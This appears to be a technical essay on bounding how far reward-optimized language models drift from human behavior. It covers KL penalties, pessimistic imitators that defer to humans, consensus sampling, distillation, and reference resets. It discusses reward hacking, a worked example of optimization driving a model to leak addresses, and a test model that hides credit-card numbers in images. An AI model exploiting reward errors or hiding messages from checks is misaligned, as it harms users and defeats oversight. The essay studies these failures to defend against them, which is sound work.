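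The bound is also enormous, at about 7 × 10¹⁹ when there are three actions, w(H) = 0.001 and α = 0.00001. Since α must be smaller than w(H), the bound grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w(H), which the paper describes as a weakness. Letting the human take every action at first is a partial remedy. This usually raises the true model's weight before the imitator begins to act, unless many rival models make nearly the same predictions during that period.

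A toy experiment is more encouraging. A travel agency employee chooses restaurants for three clients, and each choice specifies four features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. Each client wants each feature with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 3¹² (about half a million) candidate models. A client quits if the choices so far fit some other set of probabilities more than 100 times better than the client's own. The imitator used α = 10⁻¹⁴.

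Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked the employee an average of 487 times, with a spread of about 53, and no client quit. Only about 12,000 steps in each run included a request from a client, so the imitator asked on about 4% of the steps that required a decision. Its probabilities could be very cautious. After 1,000 steps of one run, the retained models assigned probabilities between 0.11 and 0.44 to a certain combination of features for the second client, so the imitator used 0.11.

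If the candidates start with equal weights, the theorem's upper bound on the sum of cubes in this experiment is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so large that it is almost no help in predicting the number of questions. The toy problem is also much easier than imitating a writer, because the candidates include the exact truth and each human choice provides evidence about four features at once.

### The combined behavior of imitator and human

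The bound I ≤ H covers only the actions that the imitator chooses itself. The human also acts when the imitator asks, so the combined probability of an action is I + θ·H, which can be as high as (1 + θ)·H. In the letter example, if model 1 is correct, the imitator forwards 30% of letters and the staff forward another 6% when it asks them. The total is 36%, compared with the 30% that the staff would forward on their own.

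At each step, the combined system satisfies the one-sided bound with c = 1 + θ_t, so its divergence from the human grows by at most ln(1 + θ_t) ≤ θ_t. The limit on the sum of cubes implies that the first t values of θ add up to at most a constant times t^(2/3). The paper's bound on KL(imitator‖demonstrator), where "imitator" means the combined system, therefore grows as t^(2/3). The bound's average per step tends to zero, but its total grows without limit.

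Another theorem in the paper guarantees that events that are very unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the combined system. The bound shrinks only with the cube of the logarithm of the event's rarity. With the toy experiment's constants after 32,768 steps, it drops below 1 only for events less probable than about e^(−6×10¹⁹). Both theorems assume that the environment responds the same way whether the imitator or the human chose the action.

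### A KL limit around people is still a KL limit

Suppose the imitator has learned enough to match the staff's probabilities almost exactly without ever exceeding them. With the running example's 5-nat limit, KL(P‖H) is then at most 5 nats instead of 12.1. But as calculated earlier, a policy at that distance from the staff can still reveal an address in 27% of its replies.

Making the event rarer among people helps slowly until its probability reaches exactly zero:

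| Human rate of A | Largest P(A) with KL(P‖H) ≤ 5 |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.27 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.20 |
| 10⁻²⁴ | 0.096 |
| e^(−500) | 0.010 |
| 0 | 0 |

If H(A) is zero, I(A) is zero too, and any policy that sometimes does A has an infinite divergence from the imitator. Cohen and colleagues therefore state their conclusion for things the demonstrators never attempt, and summarize the rule as "Don't do anything I might never do". "Never" is a strong requirement for a company, because an employee could accidentally reveal an address by pasting the wrong paragraph.

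For events that people cause occasionally, the developer needs a much tighter KL limit. Keeping P(A) below one in a million when H(A) is one in a billion requires a limit of about 0.000006 nats, which would allow almost no optimization. A cap on the probability ratio works better here too. If the imitator never gives an event a higher probability than H does, best-of-16 sampling from it gives P(A) ≤ 16·H(A), or 16 in a billion, with no added term for the imitator's error.

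### When no policy is close to the imitator

A pessimistic imitator can make the optimization limit impossible to satisfy. Let Z be the total probability that the imitator I assigns to its own actions. Any policy P that always acts has KL(P‖I) of at least −ln Z, and only the imitator rescaled to sum to 1 reaches that minimum. In the letter example, the minimum is 0.22 nats, the same as before.

The minimum divergence grows with each token of a reply. If the imitator assigns 1% probability to asking at each of 400 tokens, the minimum is 4.02 nats, so a 5-nat limit leaves less than 1 nat for optimization. If the retained models have no action in common at some step, the minimum is infinite.

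Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest that the optimized policy should also be able to decline to act, and ideally ask a human when it does. Giving zero reward to unfinished sequences would encourage the policy to act whenever the limit allows. They recognize that continuing to need human oversight may be a serious drawback.

### Ensembles and overconfident imitators

The pessimistic imitator has to track every candidate's weight, which is intractable for any list of candidates rich enough to describe a real writer. Cohen and colleagues report no experiments that use it as a reference for optimization, and they say that no state-of-the-art language model is trained this way.

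A developer could replace the list with an ensemble, a handful of separately trained networks, and use the lowest probability any of them gives. Cohen and colleagues think this may be a step in the right direction, but they hesitate to recommend it where catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant hypotheses. In the running example, five networks that learn from the same correspondence may all give A a probability of one in 10,000. Their minimum is then also one in 10,000, rather than the true model's one in a billion, because the true model isn't in the ensemble.

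A related method uses an ensemble to guard against errors in the reward. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains several policies on human preferences and treats each policy's log-ratio to a reference, minus an offset for each prompt, as an estimate of the reward. It takes the lowest estimate and defines the output as the best KL-penalized policy for that reward. The reference cancels in the formula for this policy, so the output can be computed by scaling each trained policy by its offset, taking the lowest value for each response, and rescaling the results to sum to 1. The pessimistic imitator takes the same kind of minimum, but this method has no option to ask, and it aims to be cautious about the reward rather than about human behavior.

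Experiments with robots show another way a reference policy can go wrong. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to imitate demonstrations with Gaussian policies. Away from the demonstrated situations, where the networks had the least evidence, their variance collapsed toward zero. Small differences in movement then make KL(P‖I) huge. With equal variances, a difference of 0.5 between the means gives a KL of 12.5 nats if the variance is 0.01 and 125 nats if it is 0.001. The training gradients also grow in proportion to one over the variance.

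Rudner and colleagues kept a reference policy's average movements fixed and changed only its variance. Lowering the variance made penalties and gradients explode and worsened performance. On a task in which a simulated hand opens a door, they gave several references the same average movements, which succeed about 80% of the time. Policies optimized against references whose variance came from neural networks, including ensembles, succeeded at most 20% of the time. Policies succeeded nearly 100% of the time when the variance came from a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance grows away from the data. The neural references already had a minimum variance of about 0.01, so setting a floor on the variance was not enough to solve the problem.

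A collapsed Gaussian gives low probability to most actions, as a pessimistic imitator does in unfamiliar situations. But it isn't pessimistic, because its probabilities sum to 1 and it must therefore put too much on its own, possibly poor, guess about what the expert would do. The Gaussian process avoids this by spreading its probability widely, which encourages exploration but also gives probability to actions the expert might never take. The experiments therefore support good uncertainty estimates more than pessimism. They do suggest that a pessimistic reference could cause similar training problems if the policy had no way to decline to act.

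### Agreement between models

Another line of work takes minima over a few complete models instead of a list of hypotheses about one demonstrator. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, split the training data into two halves and train a model on each. Call the models q₁ and q₂. One of their methods outputs each text with a probability proportional to the lower of q₁ and q₂. The lower values sum to 1 − TV(q₁, q₂), so after rescaling, the output exceeds neither model by more than a factor of

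$$c=\frac{1}{1-\mathrm{TV}(q_1,q_2)}.$$

If a copyrighted poem appears in only one half of the data, one of the two models was not trained on it and would reproduce it only by chance. The combined model is at most c times as likely as that model to reproduce it. A TV of 0.5 gives c = 2, and a TV of 0.99 gives c = 100. This is the one-sided bound I ≤ c·H, with the model that was not trained on the poem in place of H. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) notes that any training algorithm can supply the two models. But *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement* (2024) warns that the combined model may be hard to compute for text, since rescaling requires a sum over all possible texts.

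The method in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) avoids that sum. It takes k models and assumes that s of them are safe, without specifying which. It picks a model at random, draws a reply from it, and computes the probability of that reply under each of the k models. It accepts the reply with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k. After R rejections, it abstains.

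In one round, the probability of drawing and accepting a given reply is exactly the average of its s lowest probabilities. This can't exceed the average over the safe models, whichever they are. R rounds multiply the probability by at most R, so for every event A,

$$\Pr(\text{output in }A)\le R\cdot(\text{average probability of }A\text{ under the }s\text{ safest models}).$$

For the three models of the letter example with s = 2, the method answers with probability 0.35 in a single round, forwards with 0.25 and offers a refund with 0.05. With R = 3 rounds, it abstains 4.3% of the time and offers a refund 7.4% of the time. If models 1 and 2 are the safe ones, the guarantee allows refunds up to 15% of the time. With s = 1, each round uses the lowest probability that any model gives each action, as the pessimistic imitator does.

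The consensus sampler, used as the reference for optimization, satisfies the one-sided bound with c = R relative to the average of the safe models. With R = 4, this adds 1.39 nats to the divergence bound. Extending the bound to people also requires that the safe models not overestimate what people do. Suppose two imitators reveal an address once in a billion replies and a third does so constantly. With s = 2 and R = 4, consensus sampling reveals an address at most four times in a billion replies. If all three learned from the same inadequate data and reveal an address once in 10,000 replies, the bound is only four in 10,000.

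Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on hidden messages in images. For each of 30 prompts, they used two ordinary sources and a third that hid a fictitious credit card number in its images. Choosing a source at random would return an image with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. With only 30 prompts, a true failure rate of up to 12% would be compatible with this result at 95% confidence. The test was also easy, because the third source gave zero probability to every image except its own, and Kalai and colleagues present it as a sanity check.

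The main obstacle is low overlap between models. The method abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R, where Z is now the probability of accepting a reply in one round. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little on long texts. Suppose two safe models each put 1% of their probability at every token on words the other never uses. Over 400 tokens their overlap is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 0.018, and with one hostile model in the group, Z can be as low as 0.009. Getting an answer 90% of the time then takes about 255 rounds, which loosens the guarantee by a factor of about 255. Short, constrained outputs such as yes-or-no decisions are more promising. For longer outputs, Kalai and colleagues suggest training models to stay near a common distribution, perhaps that of a small model unlikely to hide anything.

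*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticizes consensus sampling for abstaining often and proposes a version that always answers. After R rejections, it chooses among the rejected replies that came closest to acceptance. Its bound on the probability of an unsafe output is

$$R\cdot\mu+(1-Z)^R\cdot\rho,$$

where μ is the average risk of the safe models and ρ is the risk when the method has to fall back on a rejected reply. The paper treats the second term as negligible for large R. That works only when R is much larger than 1/Z. If Z is 0.009 and R is 20, the method falls back on a rejected reply 83% of the time, and the proof contains no useful limit on ρ. Reducing this to 1% takes about 510 rounds, and the first term is then 510 times the risk of the safe models.

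## Distilled imitators and chains with more than two links

When one model imitates another, the developer can compute the probability that each gives to any reply. On-policy distillation uses those probabilities to train a student model to match its teacher. The student generates replies, the teacher assigns probabilities to their tokens, and training lowers KL(student‖teacher), which penalizes the student for giving replies more probability than the teacher does.

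Suppose the company distills its imitator (the teacher) into a smaller model (the student) that costs less to run, then optimizes the student for reward. The chain from policy to staff now has three links: policy to student, student to teacher, and teacher to staff. Replacing the reference during optimization adds more links.

### What distillation guarantees

Liu and colleagues proved how closely a student can match its teacher. Their learner picks one of M candidate students after seeing N complete texts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen student satisfies

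$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{student}\,\|\,\text{teacher})\le C_{\mathrm{app}}\cdot\mathrm{KL}(\text{best candidate}\,\|\,\text{teacher})+C_{\mathrm{est}}\,\frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{N}.$$

The first term covers the case where no candidate matches the teacher exactly, and the second shrinks with more data. The two factors depend on who writes the training texts and what feedback the teacher provides on them. Full feedback gives the teacher's whole distribution over next tokens, while action feedback gives only the probability of the token actually written.

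| Who writes | Feedback | C_app | C_est |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Full | about B | about B |
| Teacher | Full | about B | about B |
| Teacher | Action | about B | about B |
| Student | Action | not settled | at least about B·m/ln(em) |

Here B comes from a bound on trajectory likelihood ratios, under which no candidate gives any text more than e^B times the teacher's probability. The full-feedback results also hold under a weaker condition on the average squared divergence. In the last row, m is the smallest of the number of possible actions, the number of candidates and e^B. Learning from student-written text takes more data there because the student may never try the tokens the teacher prefers, and so never learn their probabilities. Teacher-written text shows those preferences by itself.

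B can be large for long replies, because overestimates of single tokens add up.

Common training objectives can fall far short of providing the guarantee. Liu and colleagues construct a case with two students and two steps, recast here as replies to letters, half of which are complaints. The teacher opens a reply to a complaint with a joke about once in 22,000 times, but the bad student does so almost every time. The good student jokes as rarely as the teacher, but if it did joke, it would continue in a way the teacher almost never would.

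The good student's divergence from the teacher is below 0.001 nats, and the bad student's is above 4. But if training starts with the bad student, the transcripts are full of jokes. On those transcripts, the good student has a loss of about 40 nats for its continuations, while the bad student has a loss of about 10 for its openings. So the learner keeps the bad student, which writes more jokes. With a random start, it ends up with the bad student about half the time, even after 1,000 episodes. The proof covers KL in both directions, mixtures of the two, and clipped losses.

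The remedy is to weight a candidate's error after each beginning by the probability that the candidate would write that beginning. Liu and colleagues' algorithm also caps each text's total loss at 1, so that the choice of candidate doesn't depend on a few texts with very large losses. The algorithm has to keep a weight for every candidate, which is impossible for neural networks, and they leave practical versions to future work.

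### What this adds to a chain

Unlike likelihood training, distillation would make KL(I‖H) small if people could act as the teacher. A small KL(I‖H) does not by itself bound KL(P‖H), but if I ≤ e^B·H, then KL(P‖H) ≤ KL(P‖I) + B.

Liu and colleagues assume the ratio bound for every candidate, so it holds before training begins and even for the worst student. Training does not produce it. A small KL(I‖H) still helps if the policy stays close to the imitator. At order α = 1 + 1/B, the Rényi bound on KL(P‖H) has a coefficient of B + 1 on KL(P‖I). The ratio bound also implies that D_α(I‖H) at this order is at most (2 + 2/B)·KL(I‖H), because ln(I/H) can't exceed B and its average square over the imitator's replies is at most (B + 2)·KL(I‖H). Therefore

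$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,H)\le(B+1)\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,I)+\left(2+\tfrac{2}{B}\right)\mathrm{KL}(I\,\|\,H).$$

In the running example, B is 11.5 and KL(I‖H) is 0.001. If optimization is limited to 0.1 nats, this bound is 1.25 nats, compared with 11.6 from adding B. The actual value is at most 0.36. Above roughly 1 nat of optimization, adding B gives the better bound.

Between two models, a developer can enforce the ratio bound instead of assuming it. The system can compute the student/teacher probability ratio for each finished reply, discard any reply whose ratio exceeds e^B, and draw again. If it discards a share d of replies, the ratios for the remaining replies are at most e^B/(1 − d).

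None of this fixes the last link, between the teacher and the people it learned from by likelihood training. A student that matches the teacher perfectly also matches its mistakes. In the running example, the small model would reveal an address once in 10,000 replies, just as the large one does.

### People do not report probabilities

Distillation requires the teacher's probability for every token the student writes. An employee who reads a draft letter can say what they would have written, but can't tell you that they would have used a particular sentence in only one of a billion such letters.

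The known workaround is to estimate the ratio between the two distributions from samples of each. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish human samples from the imitator's. Where it can do so easily, the ratio must be far from 1. Training alternates between the discriminator and the imitator, which learns to lower the divergence that the discriminator estimates. Ke and colleagues show how to do this for many divergences, including KL(learner‖expert).

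In one test, an expert chooses between two actions equally often and never takes a third. Learners trained on estimates of KL(expert‖learner) took the third action 22% of the time. A learner trained on KL(learner‖expert) put 77% of its probability on a single action.

However, the estimate is only a lower bound, and a safety guarantee needs an upper bound. A discriminator that can't represent the true ratio underestimates the divergence. For KL(learner‖expert), the method also loses some of the divergence by comparing single steps instead of whole trajectories. Ke and colleagues add that the ratio may be complicated to learn and that training may converge slowly. In their tests, the policies that looked best often had estimates well below the true values, though more so for the other divergences than for KL(learner‖expert).

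Rare events make the estimate worse. Suppose the company gives a discriminator a million staff replies, none of which reveals an address, and 100,000 imitator replies, ten of which do. With 95% confidence, the staff's rate is below about three in a million, so the imitator overestimates the event's probability by a factor of at least 33. The true factor is 100,000, but the data are also consistent with a factor of 33 or an infinite one.

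### Resetting the reference

Every link so far has had a fixed reference. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes a penalty toward the initial imitator as the de facto standard for training on human preferences. According to *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026), though, many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty because it held back performance, following a 2025 method called DAPO.

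*Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that during long training runs the penalty came to dominate the loss, and the policy almost stopped changing. As a compromise, its recipe periodically resets the reference to a recent copy of the policy and restarts the optimizer's internal state. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the same technique in a recipe called ProRL, and says that standard training of this kind stalls after a few hundred steps. A reset returns the measured penalty to zero but doesn't change the policy's distance from the first imitator.

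The total KL divergence can grow much faster than the sum of the divergences from each round. For Gaussians of equal variance, KL is proportional to the squared distance between the means, so n steps of ε nats in one direction give n²·ε nats. Twenty steps of 0.1 nats give 40 nats. The total would equal their sum, 2 nats, only if each step were at right angles to all the others. Optimization tends to move in the same direction each round because the reward function stays the same. If the reward increases linearly with the Gaussian's variable, each round shifts the mean by the same amount.

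Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give the general formula. If each round finds the exact optimum for penalty strength λ, the policy after n rounds is

$$P_n(x)\propto I(x)\,e^{n\,r(x)/\lambda}.$$

Running n rounds with a penalty of λ produces the same policy as running one round with a penalty of λ/n. Twenty rounds with a strong penalty therefore have the same result as one round with a penalty a twentieth as strong.

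In the running example, let the reward be 1 for revealing an address and 0 otherwise, and let λ be 1:

| Round | P(A) | KL from previous policy | Sum of rounds so far | KL(P‖I) | KL(P‖H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00027 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.059 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.117 | 0.36 | 5.7 | 13.6 |
| 20 | 0.99998 | 0.00001 | 0.50 | 9.21 | 20.7 |

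A developer who watched only the current penalty would never see it exceed 0.12 nats. By round 20 the penalty is almost zero because the policy barely changes anymore.

Bounded rewards eventually stop the quadratic growth. With rewards between 0 and 1, a round can raise any reply's probability by a factor of at most e^{1/λ}. These factors multiply, so after n rounds D_∞(P‖I) is at most n/λ, and KL(P‖I) is no larger. Capping the probability ratio in each round therefore keeps the total from growing faster than linearly, but limiting the KL in each round does not.

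### Why developers reset anyway

If resets only weakened the penalty, developers could use a weaker penalty instead. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested whether that is all resets do, using summaries of Reddit posts. A large reward model stood in for people's true preferences. The researchers rewarded the policy using a separate model trained on the large model's judgments, and scored the policy's summaries with the large model, so they could see when the two models' scores diverged.

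They plotted the true score against KL from the initial model, and no fixed penalty they tried matched the scores of runs with resets. With resets, the share of a 1-billion-parameter model's summaries that beat the reference summary rose from 62.2% to 78.1%. Smaller models improved the most, and one 1.5-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with resets (82.0% against 82.5%). In a second set of experiments, on general instructions, resets beat a fixed penalty for only one of three model sizes.

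Ackermann and colleagues think resets help by steering training toward flat regions, where small changes to the model barely affect the reward. After each reset, the gradient rose sharply and then fell, and the reward model's errors on the policy's own summaries fell with it. Two policies can have the same theoretical optimum and still end up different after a finite training run.

Huang and colleagues offer another explanation. With a fixed reference, the policy can't improve much unless the penalty is weak. Under a weak penalty, a basic training algorithm can drive the probability of the best reply almost to zero while average reward rises, and it can then need exponentially many steps to recover that probability. They prove this can happen even if the imitator starts with a good chance of writing the best reply. If each round instead stays near its reference and comes close enough to that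 round's optimum, then for most prompts every policy along the way writes a best reply at least half as often as the imitator does.

"Best" here means highest-scoring, so if the reward function favors revealing addresses, the theorem guarantees that training will not lose the ability to reveal them. The theorem concerns reaching the optimum efficiently, so it supports resets more strongly when the reward is reliable, as with checkable mathematics answers, than when the developer needs the penalty to guard against reward errors.

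### Keeping the first imitator as well

A developer can penalize distance from both the previous policy and the first imitator. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) does this for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The reference model was updated during training and drifted from the pretrained model, which increased the risk that training would exploit the reward model and produce poor images. The method therefore adds a second KL penalty toward the pretrained model. The strength of this penalty adapts to the reward because a large fixed penalty slowed learning.

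The exact solution shows what the second penalty does. Let the total strength be λ, with a share s on the first imitator and the rest on the previous policy. Each round then gives

$$P_{n+1}(x)\propto I(x)^{s}\,P_n(x)^{1-s}\,e^{r(x)/\lambda}.$$

The multiplier of the reward in the exponent now approaches 1/(sλ) instead of growing without limit. This is the value it would have after one round with the first imitator as the only reference and a penalty of sλ. With λ = 1, the rate of leaked addresses never exceeds 0.074% if half the penalty is on the first imitator, but it approaches 69% if only a tenth is. The penalty toward the previous policy affects how quickly the policy approaches its limit, but not the limit itself.

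With rewards between 0 and 1, KL(P‖I) stays below 1/(sλ). This argument needs the same reward in every round. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) proves a weaker bound for a method that re-estimates the value of each action as the policy changes. After t − 1 updates, the policy's divergence from the first model in any state is at most (t − 1)·r_max/λ, where r_max is the largest reward and λ is now the strength of the penalty toward the first model. The bound grows with each update because the new estimates can move the policy further.

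Even a developer who uses only a moving reference can store the first imitator and measure the accumulated distance from it. The direction of the KL divergence matters here too. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) compares updates by KL(first model‖updated model), with the first model fixed, to detect lost abilities. In round 10 of the running example, that divergence is 1.16 nats, while KL(P‖I) is 5.7 nats.

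### Several references at once

The references can also be separate models instead of successive versions of one. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) shows that a weighted sum of KL penalties toward several models equals, apart from a constant, a single penalty toward their normalized geometric average. The policy that maximizes expected reward r minus λ times this single penalty is exactly that average multiplied by e^{r/λ} and rescaled.

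A geometric average partly corrects an overestimate that only one reference makes. Suppose the company trains two imitators on different archives, and one reveals an address once in 10,000 replies while the other does so once in a billion. Their equally weighted geometric average reveals an address about once in three million replies. If any reference gives a reply zero probability, so does the average. The average does not correct an error that all the references share, and neither would an ensemble.

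The same paper describes an earlier approximation by Le and colleagues that uses a weighted harmonic average instead. It gives this event a probability of about one in 500 million. Before rescaling, a harmonic average of k equally weighted models is at most k times the lowest of their probabilities, while a geometric average can exceed the lowest by any factor. A developer worried about overestimation might therefore prefer the approximation to the exact solution. If one of the two imitators never overestimated the staff's probability of giving a reply, the harmonic average before rescaling would be at most twice the staff's probability. But the rescaling factor could be large for long replies, because the two imitators may overlap very little on them.

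## Measuring the two gaps in current language models

The bounds so far treat both gaps as known. A developer can measure the optimization gap fairly well, because they can calculate both P(x) and I(x) for any reply x. The imitation gap is harder to measure, because nobody can calculate H(x).

### Sampling the optimization gap

KL(P‖I) is a sum over every possible reply, and there are too many to add up. The usual estimator averages ln(P/I) over replies sampled from the policy. This estimate is correct on average but noisy, and a small sample can give a negative value, although the true divergence is never negative.

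In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) reduce the noise in KL estimates made from sampled text. At each position, they replace the log-ratio for the token the policy sampled with the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions. They prove that the new estimator has the same average and is never noisier. They tested the estimator on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, which they had tuned to write positive film reviews. With one reply per prompt, the estimates averaged 6.76, and their standard deviation fell from 0.16 to 0.11.

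Another common estimator, K3, adds I/P − 1 to each log-ratio. The addition averages to zero in theory and keeps every term from being negative. But I/P can be enormous for a reply the policy has learned to avoid, such as a negative review. In the same test, K3 gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. Amini and colleagues attribute the low average to numerical instability and the noise to rare negative reviews.

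All of these estimators can miss replies that are rare under the policy but far more likely than under the imitator. Suppose optimization raises the rate of an event from one in a billion to one in ten thousand. This adds only 0.001 nats to KL(P‖I), and a sample of 1,000 replies has a 90% chance of missing the event. Yet D_∞(P‖I) is at least 11.5 nats. The estimator of Amini and colleagues accounts for a rare token after a common beginning, but not for a beginning that never appears in the sample.

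Replies that sampling misses can also matter for KL. After 1,000 samples, a kind of reply that never appeared could still make up 0.3% of the policy's output, at 95% confidence. If ln(P/I) were 2,000 for those replies, they would add 6 nats to the KL.

Total variation doesn't have this problem, because it equals the average of max(0, 1 − I/P) over the policy's replies. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so 10,000 replies give a standard error of at most 0.005. A developer can measure TV(P,I) directly instead of converting a KL value with Pinsker's inequality. The same method works for the hockey-stick divergence E_γ(P‖I), with γ·I/P in place of I/P.

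### How large the gap is in practice

Few divergence totals for whole replies have been published. One is the 6.76 for the film-review model, which is in nats if the logarithm is natural, as it usually is in this field. The model's replies continued prompts of two to eight tokens. Amini and colleagues also trained 36 versions of the model by reinforcement learning, with penalty strengths from 0.01 to 0.1, and some had totals below 5. These small models had a simple task, so they are weak evidence about the systems of 2026.

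Lambert reports that reinforcement learning typically produces a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, which stays below 1.84 nats for n = 16. He adds that researchers watch this divergence closely during training because a very large value can indicate a bug.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026) describes a base model (one that has only learned to predict text) and its version tuned by reinforcement learning as close on individual tokens. But even a divergence of 0.005 nats per token would add up to 50 nats over a 10,000-token chain of reasoning.

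### Where developers still use the penalty

Lambert reports that most training on human preferences still uses a KL penalty. Direct preference optimization includes the penalty in its formula, so developers can set the penalty's strength without adding a separate term.

Practice is more divided for verifiable rewards, where a program checks the output, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the correct one. Many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty. Lambert links this to longer training runs and rewards that are harder to exploit. He cites Magistral, OpenReasonerZero and Skywork OR-1 among his examples, but gives no overall count. Without the penalty, nothing in the training objective limits KL(P‖I), although the developer can still measure it.

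The gap may stay moderate anyway. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues in which reinforcement learning tended to find solutions closer to the original model than supervised training did. The divergence between the original and tuned models also predicted how much the tuned model forgot. However, Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL(I‖P), which can be small even when KL(P‖I) is large.

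A developer who includes a penalty may still not be penalizing KL(P‖I). Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared four ways of adding an estimate of this divergence to training. Subtracting the plain log-ratio from the reward gives the correct gradient (the direction in which training adjusts the model). Adding the same log-ratio to the loss gives a gradient that averages to zero, so the penalty contributes only noise.

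K3 in the loss, which the popular GRPO algorithm uses, trained stably but in effect penalizes KL(I‖P) at each token. This is the wrong direction for preventing a policy from doing what the imitator rarely does. In the running example, revealing an address earns a reward of 1. If a single token decides whether the reply reveals one, then at a penalty strength of 0.2, the optimal policy reveals an address 1.5% of the time under KL(P‖I) but 80% of the time under KL(I‖P). At a strength of 1, the rates are 0.027% and 1%. The order reverses for very weak penalties, where both policies nearly always reveal an address.

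*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) explains that a popular implementation also ignores how early tokens affect later ones. It follows only the gradients of the token-level KL values, so it doesn't penalize the policy for favoring early tokens that lead to more divergence later.

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with replies of up to 1,024 tokens. With a penalty strength of 0.05, using the correct gradient outperformed using K3 in the loss by an average of 6% on mathematics and 19% on other subjects for Qwen, and by 16% and 4% for Llama. Weaker penalties gave higher scores, which helps explain why developers of reasoning models remove the penalty. But the penalty stabilized training when the policy learned from replies generated by its older versions.

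### What human samples reveal about the imitation gap

As Chen and colleagues note, the average loss on human text gives developers only an upper bound on KL(H‖I), because the loss also includes the unknown entropy of H.

The bound is very loose. If an imitator's loss is 2 nats per token, the bound for a 400-token reply is 800 nats. To show that the gap was below 1 nat, a developer would have to know the entropy of human replies to within 0.0025 nats per token.

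Comparing two imitators is more informative because the unknown entropy cancels. If a newer model's loss on the same replies is 0.02 nats per token lower, KL(H‖I) for the older model must be at least 8 nats over 400 tokens. The improvement therefore gives a lower bound on the older model's gap, but doesn't show how much of it remains in the newer model.

For D_α(I‖H) and D_∞(I‖H), human samples don't give even a loose upper bound. Suppose the company finds no leaked address in a million staff replies, while the imitator leaks one in 10,000 replies. Many different human rates fit this evidence:

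| Staff rate | Chance of no instance in a million | D_2(I‖H) | D_∞(I‖H) | KL(P‖H) of the reward-seeking 5-nat policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in a million | 5% | 0.003 | 3.5 | 7.2 |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9% | 2.40 | 11.5 | 12.1 |
| 1 in a trillion | 99.9999% | 9.21 | 18.4 | 16.3 |
| 0 | 100% | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |

An event's absence from the million replies can rule out a high human rate, but it can't establish the minimum human rate needed to bound these divergences. With a billion replies, the same problem would remain for rarer events.

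The company could assume that its staff do everything at least 1/100,000 as often as the imitator does, but that only restates the bound D_∞(I‖H) ≤ 11.5.

### Detectors as evidence

A program that distinguishes human text from model text gives a lower bound on total variation without anyone having to know H. Suppose half of the test texts come from people and half from a model Q, and let E be the set of texts that the detector labels as the model's. Its accuracy a is then ½·Q(E) + ½·(1 − H(E)), so Q(E) − H(E) = 2a − 1. TV is at least as large as this difference:

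$$\mathrm{TV}(Q,H)\ge 2a-1.$$

Detector accuracy of 99% implies that TV is at least 0.98, but accuracy of 50% doesn't rule out a large TV, because a better detector might still separate the texts.

There is strong evidence that text from post-trained models, which developers have tuned to follow instructions or earn rewards, differs from human text. In 2026, Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors on 495 human passages and on AI text from simple prompts. According to The Decoder, the human passages came from 99 writers of blogs, fiction and scientific work, and all predated ChatGPT's release. No detector missed more than 0.7% of this AI text, and neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any human passage. Even if those two detectors' true false-alarm rate were 0.6%, roughly the 95% upper confidence bound given no flags in 495 passages, the TV between human text and this AI text would be at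 least 0.987.

Researchers have also trained detectors for particular models. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) reports their accuracy on Llama 3.3 70B. *When Detection Fails* (2025) does the same for tweets from GPT-4o-mini and from models fine-tuned to write more convincing ones. If the test sets were balanced, the accuracies imply these bounds:

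| Text | Accuracy | Lower bound on TV |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, news | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, scientific abstracts | 0.988 | 0.976 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, reviews | 0.984 | 0.968 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, answers to questions | 0.887 | 0.773 |
| GPT-4o-mini, tweets | 0.997 | 0.994 |
| Most evasive fine-tuned model, tweets | about 0.70 | about 0.4 |

The fine-tuned models show how much the bound depends on the detector. No off-the-shelf detector exceeded 61% accuracy on their tweets, so the lower bound on TV from these detectors would be at most 0.22.

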